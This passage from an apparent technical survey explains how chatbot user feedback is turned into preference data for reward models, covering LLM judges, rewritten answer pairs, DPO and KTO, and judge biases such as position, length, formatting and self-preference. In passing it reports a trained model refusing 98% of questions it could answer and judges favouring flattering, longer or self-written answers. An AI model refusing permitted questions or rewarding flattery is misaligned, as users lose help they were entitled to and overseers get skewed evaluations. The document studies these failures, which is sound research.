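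The collapses probably overstate the danger to a large product. These runs had at most six lessons on the first night, so one bad lesson could make up most of the training, whereas a company can collect thousands of clicks before training. The third version also had an advantage, because its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the mistake that had caused the earlier collapses. Still, bigger judges will probably still confuse thanks with approval, since the 32B model that labelled the judge's training data mistook about half of the politely unhappy reactions for approval.

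Abstaining on unclear reactions doesn't help when a user is clear but mistaken. Kongsilp also ran the third version in a customer-service simulation, where customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the agent had done what they asked. They often sincerely thanked the agent after it had failed. The judge read their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Users also often can't tell whether a medical answer is right, so a thumbs-up is better evidence that the answer was clear or reassuring than that it was correct. Only checking the answer itself can establish whether it was correct.

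### Whose preferences are left

One objection to letting a judge overrule users is that it replaces their preferences with its own. This is true of the two simplest rules. If a team reverses every click the judge disputes, every label is the judge's prediction, and the clicks make no difference. If the team drops every disputed click instead, every remaining label matches the judge's prediction. Users then influence only which answers stay in the data, and a reward model trained on that data has no examples of users disagreeing with the judge.

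Users have a real say only if some of their clicks count even when the judge disagrees. Peng and colleagues' refusal check allows this because it overrides user complaints in one defined situation and keeps the rest. A team could add similar checks for other faults it can verify, such as a wrong drug dose, and keep the user's click in all other cases.

The main labelling step in the same work gives the judge more freedom. When a user's follow-up message is unclear, the instructions allow the judge to assess the quality of the answer and record positive engagement if it is good or a rejection if it is poor. Some of the feedback that WildReward attributes to users may therefore be the judge's opinion.

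A judge's errors can cluster on a single topic, which makes them matter more than if they were scattered. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or admit ignorance. One judge wrongly rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained with that judge refused 98% of new questions of this kind, although it could answer 94% of them when the researchers blocked "I don't know". The problem did not show in the model's overall accuracy or refusal rate. That judge supplied the reward directly, but a filter that made the same errors would remove deserved likes on the affected topic and keep undeserved dislikes.

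The list of faults reflects a choice about what matters. None of Quark's six headings covers warmth, so the judge may have nowhere to record a user's objection to a cold answer to a frightening question. *JudgeProfile* (2026) argues more generally that helping a judge perceive answers more accurately doesn't settle whose standards it should apply. It recommends specifying which qualities a judge should put first and how it should trade them off. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that LLM judges often miss real corrections, so better perception isn't guaranteed either.

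Leaving every click alone, however, lets a minority of users shape the model for everyone. Most users never click, and a few hundred complaints about correct refusals were enough to change how a reward model treats refusals. Overruling users is easiest to justify on facts and safety, where they can be wrong and other people may bear the consequences, and hardest to justify on length, tone and format, where users are the authority on what they want. The personal-wishes filter roughly follows this distinction, but it discards complaints about taste instead of deferring to them, so users have no influence on those matters unless the team collects that feedback separately.

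## Making preference pairs from single ratings

A click that passes the judge's filter still applies to only one answer, and both DPO and the Bradley–Terry loss need a second answer to the same prompt. Logs rarely contain one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, searched 88,920 WildChat conversations for cases where a user complained, the chatbot tried again and the user was satisfied. They found 491, or about one conversation in 180.

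Showing different answers to different users also produces real pairs. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang et al., 2023) describes how the neighbourhood network Nextdoor did this with the subject lines of its notification emails. Separate groups of users got the same post under different subject lines, and the line with the higher click-through rate became the preferred one. This is practical for Nextdoor because it sends each post about 600 times. Chatbots rarely get the same question 600 times in the same words, so chatbot teams usually have a language model write the missing answer in each pair.

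### Rewriting or resampling the answer

*Quark Medical Alignment* makes preference pairs from single ratings in two ways. In the first, which the team calls reverse modification, a language model rewrites the rated answer using the faults or strengths that the judge named. In the second, resampling, different versions of the chatbot answer the question again at various temperature settings, which control how random the output is.

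Suppose a user asks how often an adult can take paracetamol for a headache. The chatbot replies that the usual dose is one or two 500 mg tablets every four to six hours, and the user clicks thumbs-down.

1. The judge notices that the answer gives no daily maximum. It records a completeness fault and predicts a dislike, which matches the click, so the rating stays in the data.
2. A language model receives the answer and the named fault, and adds that the limit is eight tablets in 24 hours.
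3. The new version becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one.
4. Another LLM judge compares the two. If it also prefers the new version, the pair goes into the training set.

If the original answer had included the limit and received a thumbs-up, the judge would have named the limit as a strength. The rewriter would then have removed it, and the original would have been the preferred answer.

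The finished pairs are used to train a scalar reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. Each pair contains two answers and a label for the preferred one, but not the judge's reasons, so the model has to infer that the daily limit made the difference.

Rewriting a disliked answer to make a preference pair works only if the rewriter fixes a real fault without breaking anything else. The fault doesn't have to be the one that annoyed the user. Even an undeserved dislike can produce a correct pair, because a decent answer can still be improved. But that pair reflects the judge's opinion of what was missing, and the user did little more than pick which answer gets rewritten.

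Damaging a liked answer works better for some subjects than others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash corrupt good answers by swapping a name or number, reversing a condition, inverting cause and effect, or leaving out something essential. When people checked the results, 92% of 64 answers to hard technical questions had become invalid, compared with only 59% of 32 creative writing answers, where changing one detail may not make a story worse.

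The damage should also resemble mistakes that the policy makes. Otherwise the reward model learns to detect traces of the editing, or faults that rarely appear in the policy's answers. Wang, Li and colleagues argue along similar lines for using answers that real users complained about, since those show how the chatbot fails in practice.

Resampled answers look natural, but it is uncertain which answer in a pair is better. If users mostly like answers that are above the chatbot's average, a fresh answer is probably worse than a liked one, but many fresh answers will be about as good. When the Quark team's annotators compared medical answers for its other reward models, they found no clear winner in about half of the pairs.

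The team put some of those ties to use by adding a loss meant to pull the two scores together. With 3,500 multi-turn pairs, adding 500 ties raised accuracy on multi-turn dialogue from 76.7% to 79.6%, but adding 1,000 lowered it to 74.6%. (The formula in the paper is −log σ(|r₁ − r₂|), which would push tied scores apart. A minus sign in front of the absolute value would give the effect the team describes.)

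### Using what the user said next

A complaint in the next message is more informative than a thumbs-down because the user often says what to change. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built 20,281 pairs from such messages in WildChat. GPT-4 identifies messages that express dissatisfaction, using nine criteria such as requests for revision and reports of factual errors. It then summarises what the user wants, such as concise and direct answers. The prompt is the conversation up to the disliked answer, and that answer is the rejected one. GPT-4 writes the preferred answer using instructions that include the summary and tell it to keep the response safe.

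This assumes that GPT-4 understood the complaint and can act on it. Shi and colleagues tested 500 pairs by giving GPT-4 the user's preferences as a checklist and asking which answer was better. The intended answer won in over 70% of the pairs that GPT-4 wrote, and the researchers kept all of these pairs, including the ties and losses. When smaller models wrote both answers, the intended one won only about half the time, so the researchers discarded the pairs that failed this check. The check is rough, since GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 57% of such comparisons and the annotators agreed with one another on 63%.

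Training on these pairs raised the length-controlled win rate of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general requests. But pairs that GPT-4 wrote and ranked for UltraFeedback prompts, with no user feedback, raised it to 32.5%. For Qwen 2, the UltraFeedback pairs gave a slightly higher win rate, 40.6% against 39.4%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning from GPT-4.

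DRIFT keeps the disliked answer as the rejected one and has the current policy write the preferred answer, given the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. This requires neither a stronger model nor a reward model. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO, then writes new preferred answers for the next round. The method assumes that the policy's new answer is usually better than the disliked one.

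Wang, Li and colleagues state a weaker condition, the reward margin hypothesis. It requires that, for at least some share of pairs, the new answer is better by a minimum amount and the policy does not yet separate the two answers strongly. Under the further assumption that training on those pairs pushes the policy in a good direction, they derive a guarantee that a small training step improves it on average. But the proof sketch leaves out the remaining pairs, which could push the policy the other way and cancel the gain if they are in the wrong order.

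Two rounds of DRIFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. SPIN does the reverse, treating answers that satisfied users as preferred and new policy samples as rejected, and it lowered the score to 37.9. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the drop to SPIN's fixed set of preferred answers, which becomes outdated as training continues.

Another plausible explanation is that WildChat's answers come from 2023 versions of GPT, and a newer policy writes better ones whether or not the user was satisfied. If so, many of SPIN's pairs are in the wrong order, and many of DRIFT's are in the right order for reasons unrelated to the complaint. DRIFT also worked on UltraFeedback, which has no feedback from users. It raised the 14B model from 55.1 to 59.3 there, while the same model reached at most 58.4 on WildFeedback. The results were only slightly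 worse when the policy wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint.

### When the prompt omits the complaint

Pairs built from follow-up messages can penalize the original answer for missing a requirement the user hadn't yet stated. The user who wanted a vegan pasta recipe said so only later, so a pair that uses only the original request as its prompt would teach the policy to make pasta vegan without being asked.

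Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran a similar comparison in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. GPT-4o-mini answered requests that had drawn complaints, once from scratch and once with the original answer and the complaint in view. A reward model that saw only the original request scored the answer written with the complaint in view higher 19% of the time. When the reward model also saw the complaint, the figure rose to 48%, still no better than even.

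They then fine-tuned two small models on the answers. Training on guided answers worked better than training on answers written from scratch in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but worse in all four on WildBench. They suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from a similar approach, RLHI. Llama 3.1 8B rewrites its own answer using the user's follow-up message. Another model summarises the user's past conversations into a persona, and DPO trains the policy with that persona in the prompt. The policy can then learn to give vegan recipes to a vegan user rather than to everyone. This works only if the persona contains the relevant preference.

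Users complained about ChatGPT's answers, but Jin and colleagues replaced those answers with ones that Llama reconstructed from the surrounding conversation. RLHI therefore also assumes that the reconstructed answer has the fault the user complained about.

An LLM judge preferred the trained policy's answers to ChatGPT's originals 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. The rate was 46.3% for a policy trained on rewrites made without the user's follow-up, so the follow-up accounted for nearly six points of the 19.5-point gain. Ten people also preferred RLHI's answers to the untrained model's in 72.6% of comparisons.

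For requests without a follow-up message, RLHI samples 64 answers and has a reward model score them given the user's persona. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. This needs no feedback on the request, but it depends completely on the reward model, and picking the extremes out of 64 favours answers with large scoring errors.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think a fault in the grader explains Liu, Zhang and Choi's disappointing comparison. In their own tests on real conversations, a large model fixed the user's problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. A small model did so in 53% of cases with the feedback and 26% without it. They then had a strong LLM judge compare the two answers in cases where only the one written with feedback had fixed the problem. The judge chose that answer in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's.

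The 34% is unreliable because the automatic test for whether a problem was fixed agreed poorly with human annotators on this data (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On deliberately corrupted answers, where the same test was reliable, the judge chose correctly in 55% and 81% of cases. Even 55% accuracy is a serious weakness in a final check on pairs. If a team drops every pair that such a judge disagrees with, it will lose many of the corrections that the model couldn't have made without the user.

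### How many pairs are correct

The Quark team audited preference pairs and reported that 92% were correct when the pair included an answer with a real click, compared with 83% for purely synthetic pairs, in which neither answer had one. The paper's counts also appear to show how often the preferred answer was the longer one.

| Source of the pair | Correct order | Preferred answer longer | Mean length, preferred and rejected |
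|---|---|---|---|
| Liked answer | 59 of 64 | 64 of 64 | 650 and 400 |
| Disliked answer | 33 of 36 | 12 of 33 | 517 and 537 |
| Purely synthetic | 83 of 100 | 69 of 100 | 567 and 434 |

(The paper labels the last row ambiguously, but its 83 correct pairs match the percentage for synthetic data.)

The team concludes that keeping real user signals matters. With about 100 pairs on each side, the standard error of the difference is

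√(0.92 × 0.08 / 100 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 100) = 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. The nine-point gap is about 1.9 standard errors, so chance alone would produce one at least this large, in either direction, about 5% of the time. Real clicks probably help, but the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to 18 points.

Only 76% of raw dislikes were reasonable, but 92% of the pairs built from disliked answers were correct. The click filter and the final check may have removed many mistakes. It also helps that a pair can be correct even when the dislike was unreasonable, since the original answer only has to be worse than the rewrite.

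### The longer answer always wins

For pairs from liked answers, length is a bigger concern than the errors. The preferred answer appears to be the longer one in all 64 pairs, including the five that the audit found to be wrong. It is also longer in 76 of the 97 real-click pairs with a length comparison, and in 69 of the 100 synthetic ones. A scalar model could fit much of this data by preferring longer answers.

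The construction method probably causes much of this. The easiest way to remove a strength is to delete the sentences that contain it, as in the paracetamol example. The Quark team also notes that liked answers already tend to be long. Auditing the labels for correctness can't reveal the problem, because an answer with the daily limit is better than one without it. But the label doesn't show whether the answer was preferred for the limit or for the extra sentence.

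The team addresses this by balancing lengths. For its helpfulness model, it groups examples by length and controls how many it samples from each group. It also balances lengths when sampling pairs built from clicks. The paper doesn't give the exact rule. A simple version would sort pairs by the difference in length, then draw equal numbers of pairs where the preferred answer is longer and where it is shorter, so that length alone would predict the label no better than chance.

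Only 21 of the 97 real-click pairs have a shorter preferred answer, so balancing this way would keep 42 pairs and discard 55. Giving the 21 more weight would keep all the data but amplify any errors among them. Either way, the training data would still contain no liked answer that was shorter than the one it was paired with, because all 21 come from dislikes.

There is some evidence that balancing helps. On questions about medical precautions, the Quark team trained reward models on 1,456 ordinary pairs and on 1,456 balanced ones, presumably balanced by length. Average accuracy was 70.6% with the ordinary pairs and 71.9% with the balanced ones. Changing how the rewriter damages answers could also avoid part of the problem. For example, replacing "eight tablets" with "twelve tablets" ruins the answer but barely changes its length.

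DRIFT's results also suggest that response length accounts for part of the measured gain. On AlpacaEval 2, the raw win rate of its 7B policy rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 39.7% to 42.7%, about a third as much.

### What wrong pairs do

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a pair's label is reversed at random with probability ε. The label can favour A because people prefer A and the label is intact, or because they prefer B and it is reversed:

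p' = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Quark's audit suggests an ε of 0.08 for pairs with real clicks and 0.17 for synthetic ones. If p is 0.9, the labels favour A with probability 0.836 for real-click pairs and 0.764 for synthetic pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the learned score gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.63 and 1.17, respectively. A stays ahead as long as ε is below one half.

Random errors therefore mainly increase the number of pairs needed. For answers of similar quality, an error rate of ε multiplies the information in a pair by (1 − 2ε)², which is 0.71 for the real-click pairs (8% errors) and 0.44 for the synthetic pairs (17%). A thousand clean pairs are worth about 1,400 real-click pairs or 2,300 synthetic ones. By this measure, a real-click pair is worth 1.6 synthetic pairs, so a team may reasonably prefer synthetic pairs if 1.6 of them cost much less than one real-click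 pair.

Errors that favour one kind of answer are worse. Suppose a tenth of the pairs involve safety warnings, and the rewriter, told to mend wordiness, wrongly removes the warning in 80% of them. If every other pair is correct, the overall error rate is still 8%. But within this group ε is 0.8, so a p of 0.9 becomes

0.8 + (1 − 1.6) × 0.9 = 0.26.

The reward model learns that answers with warnings are usually worse, and more data of the same kind strengthens this association. An audit of 100 pairs would include about ten with warnings. A team would notice the pattern only if it sorted the errors by type as well as counting them.

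Jin and colleagues provide the closest test on pairs built from real user feedback. They use two quality filters. One drops any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original, and the other removes data of low overall quality. They report that training on guided rewrites raised the policy's scores by 2.5 points on their user-based evaluation and 3.3 on standard tests without the filters, and by 23.4 and 17.7 with them.

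That effect is large and may explain why Liu, Zhang and Choi got so little from unfiltered rewrites. But it doesn't isolate the harm from wrong pairs, because the filter also selects pairs that match the reward model's preferences, which an LLM grader may share. Given Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results, the filter probably also rejects some real corrections.

### Training without pairs

A team can avoid all this by learning from the ratings directly. Kahneman–Tversky optimization, or KTO, trains a policy on answers marked desirable or undesirable. Its name refers to the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses differently. For each rated answer, KTO computes

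r = log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

the same log-ratio that DPO uses in its scores. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the loss in a form equivalent to

λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for a liked answer,

λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for a disliked answer.

DPO compares the preferred answer's score with the rejected answer's, while KTO compares each answer's score with z₀, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference overall. The weights λ_D (for likes) and λ_U (for dislikes) can correct an imbalance between the two. Quark's ratings are 57% likes and 43% dislikes, so setting λ_U to 1.33 times λ_D gives both kinds of rating equal total weight.

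KTO also responds less than DPO to labels that strongly contradict the policy. Suppose a user likes an answer that the policy has learned to avoid, so that β(r − z₀) is −4. With λ_D at 1, the slope of the KTO loss is 0.018, compared with 0.25 when β(r − z₀) is 0. The DPO loss has a slope of 0.98 for a pair that contradicts the policy this strongly. A mistaken click of this kind therefore does little harm under KTO, but KTO is also slow to correct the policy's mistakes.

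*KTO* (2024) reports that its method matched or outperformed pair-based methods. Results on raw user feedback are less encouraging. Liu, Zhang and Choi used KTO to train two 7B models on positive and negative follow-up messages from WildChat and from LMSYS, a set of conversations from the Chatbot Arena website.

| | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, untrained | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Vicuna, KTO on LMSYS | 6.09 | 21.3 |
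| Vicuna, KTO on WildChat | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Mistral, untrained | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Mistral, KTO on LMSYS | 3.88 | −18.8 |
| Mistral, KTO on WildChat | 5.08 | 11.7 |

KTO improved Mistral, which started out much weaker than Vicuna, but it left Vicuna unchanged or somewhat worse. The labels may be part of the reason. GPT-4o-mini classified the messages as positive, negative or no feedback, and it agreed with human annotators on only 55% of turns. Users also sometimes praised a model for the wrong thing, such as complying with a harmful request. KTO might do better with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which don't need to be classified, but users can give a thumbs-up to harmful compliance too.

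Skipping pairs makes the most sense when a team has many ratings but no trustworthy way to write or check a second answer. This is often the case in creative writing, where attempts to damage an answer often failed. Pairs are better for tasks like medical advice, where a rewriter can add a missing dose limit and a judge can check it. Both answers in a pair also respond to the same question, whereas KTO learns from likes and dislikes that may reflect the topic or the user's mood. A team can also train a scalar reward model without pairs, using binary cross-entropy for yes-or-no ratings or ordinal regression for ratings with more than two levels.

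## Testing the judge for bias

A judge compares the two answers as the last step in making a preference pair, so its mistakes become wrong labels. The most harmful mistakes are consistent ones, such as always favouring long answers or bulleted lists. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) distinguishes this kind of bias from plain error. A judge makes an error if it accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it failed to check the arithmetic, but it is biased if it accepts 7 only when the answer has a bold heading. Engineers can detect bias by changing one feature that shouldn't matter and counting how many verdicts change.

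A judge's agreement rate with people won't reveal this, and it can be hard to interpret anyway. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and recommend Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

They report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48, and attribute the gap to chance agreement. But if A, B and tie verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Ties probably explain the rest of the gap, because the 85% figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie.

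### Order of presentation

The order in which a judge reads two answers can affect its verdict. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested six small judges and found that this happens mostly when the answers are similar in quality. Order seems to act as a tiebreaker when the judge detects little other difference between them.

Running the judge on every pair in both orders tests for position bias. In this made-up example, the judge compares answers X and Y and picks either the first or the second one shown.

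| Pair | Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | second | X |
| 2 | first | second | X |
| 3 | second | first | Y |
| 4 | first | first | depends on order |
| 5 | second | first | Y |
| 6 | second | second | depends on order |
| 7 | first | second | X |
| 8 | first | first | depends on order |
| 9 | second | first | Y |
| 10 | first | first | depends on order |

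The winner changes with the order in four pairs out of ten, a flip rate of 40%. In three of those four, the judge chose whichever answer came first, a share of 75%. Over all 20 verdicts it said "first" 12 times, or 60%, which is 0.10 above an even split. That last figure is the position bias, and without ties it follows from the other two:

position bias = flip rate × |share choosing first − 0.5| = 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

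If the judge had favored the first response in two of the four unstable pairs and the second response in the other two, the position bias would be zero, but swapping the order would still change the judge's verdict on 40% of the pairs. A team therefore needs the flip rate as well.

The order also matters if a team runs each comparison only once. Suppose the team always shows the rewritten answer first, as X. The rewrite wins six of the ten comparisons, although only three of the six stable verdicts favour it.

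Norman and colleagues measured position biases on MT-Bench from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so reasoning judges may behave differently. Judges were less consistent in other tests. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers containing advertisements, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports rates from 25% to 76% for three small models.

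The same judge can also behave differently on different material. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. On a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 cases where Haiku's verdict depended on the order. In 794 of them Haiku chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and in only one did it choose whichever came first. A published figure is therefore a poor guide to how biased a judge will be on a team's own pairs.

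Running the judge repeatedly in one order doesn't reduce position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21 judges, but its verdicts were almost identical from run to run, so a majority vote would repeat the bias. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and treat disagreement as a tie. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried this on five judges. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by between 0.7 and 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially attractive, agreement fell by between 1.5 and 11.1 points.

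The loss on LLMBar matters less for building pairs, because LLMBar counts a tie as a wrong answer, while a team building pairs just drops the tied pair. Dropping ties does lose some instructive examples, since a reward model learns more from a pair with an attractive wrong answer than from one with an obvious wrong answer. A better prompt recovers some of them. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged MT-Bench pairs in both orders, it gave a tie on 32.8% of them with a bare prompt and on 12.5% when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores against a rubric.

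*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges that grade one answer at a time are biased too, favouring certain positions in the list of possible grades. A judge that predicts a like or a dislike could have the same problem, and a team can check by reversing the two options in the prompt. The paper's remedy is to average over a balanced set of option orders.

### Length

Longer answers are often more complete, so a model trained on human choices can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Judges seem to reward the appearance of substance. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) compared terse statements with versions that added an authoritative-sounding but empty clause. GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer version every time, but it marked answers down for obvious filler.

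Two of the 2026 studies disagree about how common bias toward longer answers still is. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict and got less than 0.011 for every judge, so they consider the problem small. Soumik had a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts, then scored each judge by subtracting the share of verdicts for the shorter version from the share for the longer one. The scores were +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

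All four models were also among the 21 judges, so the difference must come from the method. Soumik's method is more convincing because it is designed to change the length while keeping the content fixed. The correlation comes from natural pairs, where length and quality vary together. The correlation is also suspiciously low, since even an unbiased judge should show a positive one if better answers tend to be longer.

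A team that already has human labels can run a simpler test, which *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses for judges of images and text. The test takes the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is better. Suppose a judge scores 95% on the first group and 55% on the second, a gap of 40 points. If the preferred answer were longer as often as in Quark's pairs (76 of 97), this judge would score 86% overall and look reliable. On a set split evenly between the two groups, it would score 75%.

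Another useful check is whether the judge simply favors short answers. Soumik cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length, and each of the five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

Length bias is hard to remove with a prompt, and none of Soumik's strategies reduced it in every judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* corrects for it statistically, by estimating how much elaboration raises an answer's chance of winning and subtracting that effect. The correction helps with strongly biased judges, but it lowered Claude Haiku's recall of the best answers from 0.93 to 0.87 because that judge had little of this bias to correct. A team should therefore measure the bias before correcting it.

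### Formatting and tone

Soumik also gave judges the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings, bold text and bullet points. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only +0.10 for GPT-4o.

A preference for formatting is a bias only if it exceeds what readers want, since formatting can make an answer easier to use. On 30 of these pairs, two people preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges with strong preferences chose it 73% to 97% of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives weaker evidence of bias. The reward models it tested strongly preferred lists but disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, so the people must have liked most of the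 lists too.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found much larger disagreements between models and people over tone and wording. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and for each feature, three people compared each of 100 pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

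The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The jargon may not have caused this slight preference, but a reward model can still lower its loss by treating jargon as a sign of quality.

Zhou and colleagues provide a general test for features like these. They start with pairs that people have labelled, then have a model add the feature to the worse answer and remove it from the better one, keeping the content the same. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of the judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after these edits. Starting from correct verdicts separates bias from the judge's ordinary errors. To test for order bias, they move the better answer from first place to second.

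| Judge | Length | Formatting | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 13.0% | 12.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar, 8B) | 12.5% | 22.2% | – |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes judges more robust. The table supports this for answer order, where the three reasoning models at the top do best, but not for length or formatting, where Kimi K2 does as well or better without extended reasoning. The scalar model scores each answer separately, so order can't affect it, but formatting affects it about as much as it affects Claude.

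The rate also includes some plain inconsistency. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, so its accuracy fell by only two percentage points. Qwen3-8B changed 766 verdicts from correct to wrong and 303 from wrong to correct, and its accuracy fell by ten points. Teams that use this test should count changes in both directions.

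The simplest remedy for formatting bias is to strip the formatting from both answers before passing them to the judge, as Soumik recommends. Asking the judge for its reasoning before its verdict helps but isn't enough. It reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Training can reduce bias further. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write plausible wrong answers that exaggerate a feature, then used GRPO to train a judge to reject them. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B's bias sensitivity rate from 26.9% to 10.8%, while the same training without these examples lowered it to 20.7%. Including the examples slightly reduced general accuracy. On JudgeBench, for example, the judge scored 49.7% with them and 53.4% without them.

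The trained judge may also have overcorrected. It scored 72.1% on the original pairs but 77.4% after the worse answer gained the misleading feature. A judge that ignored such features would score about the same on both. In most of the added training examples, the exaggerated feature appeared only in the wrong answer, so the judge may have learned to penalize the feature itself. A team could counter this by adding pairs where the better answer has the list or the confident tone.

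### The judge's own writing

Judges also tend to favour text they wrote themselves. This matters for building pairs because the same model, or a closely related one, often writes the new answer and then checks whether it is better.

One proposed explanation for self-preference is familiarity, since a model's own wording is more predictable to it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing only answers that were highly predictable to the judge, which should have eliminated self-preference if familiarity fully explained it. The self-preference score was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, where 1 means no self-preference, but only 1.03 on a medical benchmark. The preference was stronger for answers that the judge identified as its own.

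In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of written answers, which removed the judge's own style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told who had made each selection. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Prompts should therefore not reveal who wrote each answer.

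Hiding the author isn't enough when the text carries the model's style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked the same answers, even with the names hidden. Showing the names reduced the effect by only about 8%.

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, or because it is too weak to detect their mistakes. In the second case, it would accept the same mistakes from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for equally wrong answers from a model of similar ability.

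A team can apply the same idea to rewrites by having models P and Q each rewrite the same disliked answers, then having each model judge both sets of rewrites against the originals.

| | P's rewrites preferred | Q's rewrites preferred |
|---|---|---|
| P as judge | 80% | 70% |
| Q as judge | 72% | 74% |

P rates its own rewrites ten points higher than Q's, while Q rates its own two points higher than P's. If P's rewrites were simply better, both judges should show a similar gap in P's favour. The gaps instead differ by 12 points, which is the combined self-preference of the two judges.

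The obvious remedy is to use a judge from a different model family, although *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write their biased examples and to check them, then repeated the check with a Qwen model to see whether using GPT-4o for both had caused a problem. The two models agreed on 83.7% of the examples. The researchers found this reassuring, but a checker that approved everything would have agreed with GPT-4o 88.1% of the time, because GPT-4o rejected only 11.9% of the examples.

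### User feedback and the grader

A biased judge can also make good training data look useless. This possibility is the main issue in a dispute over whether users' complaints help a model improve its answers.

Liu, Zhang and Choi called such complaints a noisy learning signal, partly because answers written using the complaint rarely beat answers written from scratch. They graded the answers with a scalar reward model built on Llama 3. Showing the model the complaint raised the win rate of the complaint-guided answers from 19% to 48% on LMSYS conversations and from 9% to 44% on WildChat.

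The results depend heavily on what the grader is shown. On LMSYS, Liu, Zhang and Choi also compared both kinds of new answer with the chatbot's original. When the grader was shown only the request, the guided answers beat the original 61% of the time and the answers from scratch beat it 86% of the time. When the grader was also shown the complaint, the guided answers won 89% of the time and the answers from scratch 81%. It still wasn't shown the answer that had prompted the complaint, so a message such as "that's wrong" would have given it very little information.

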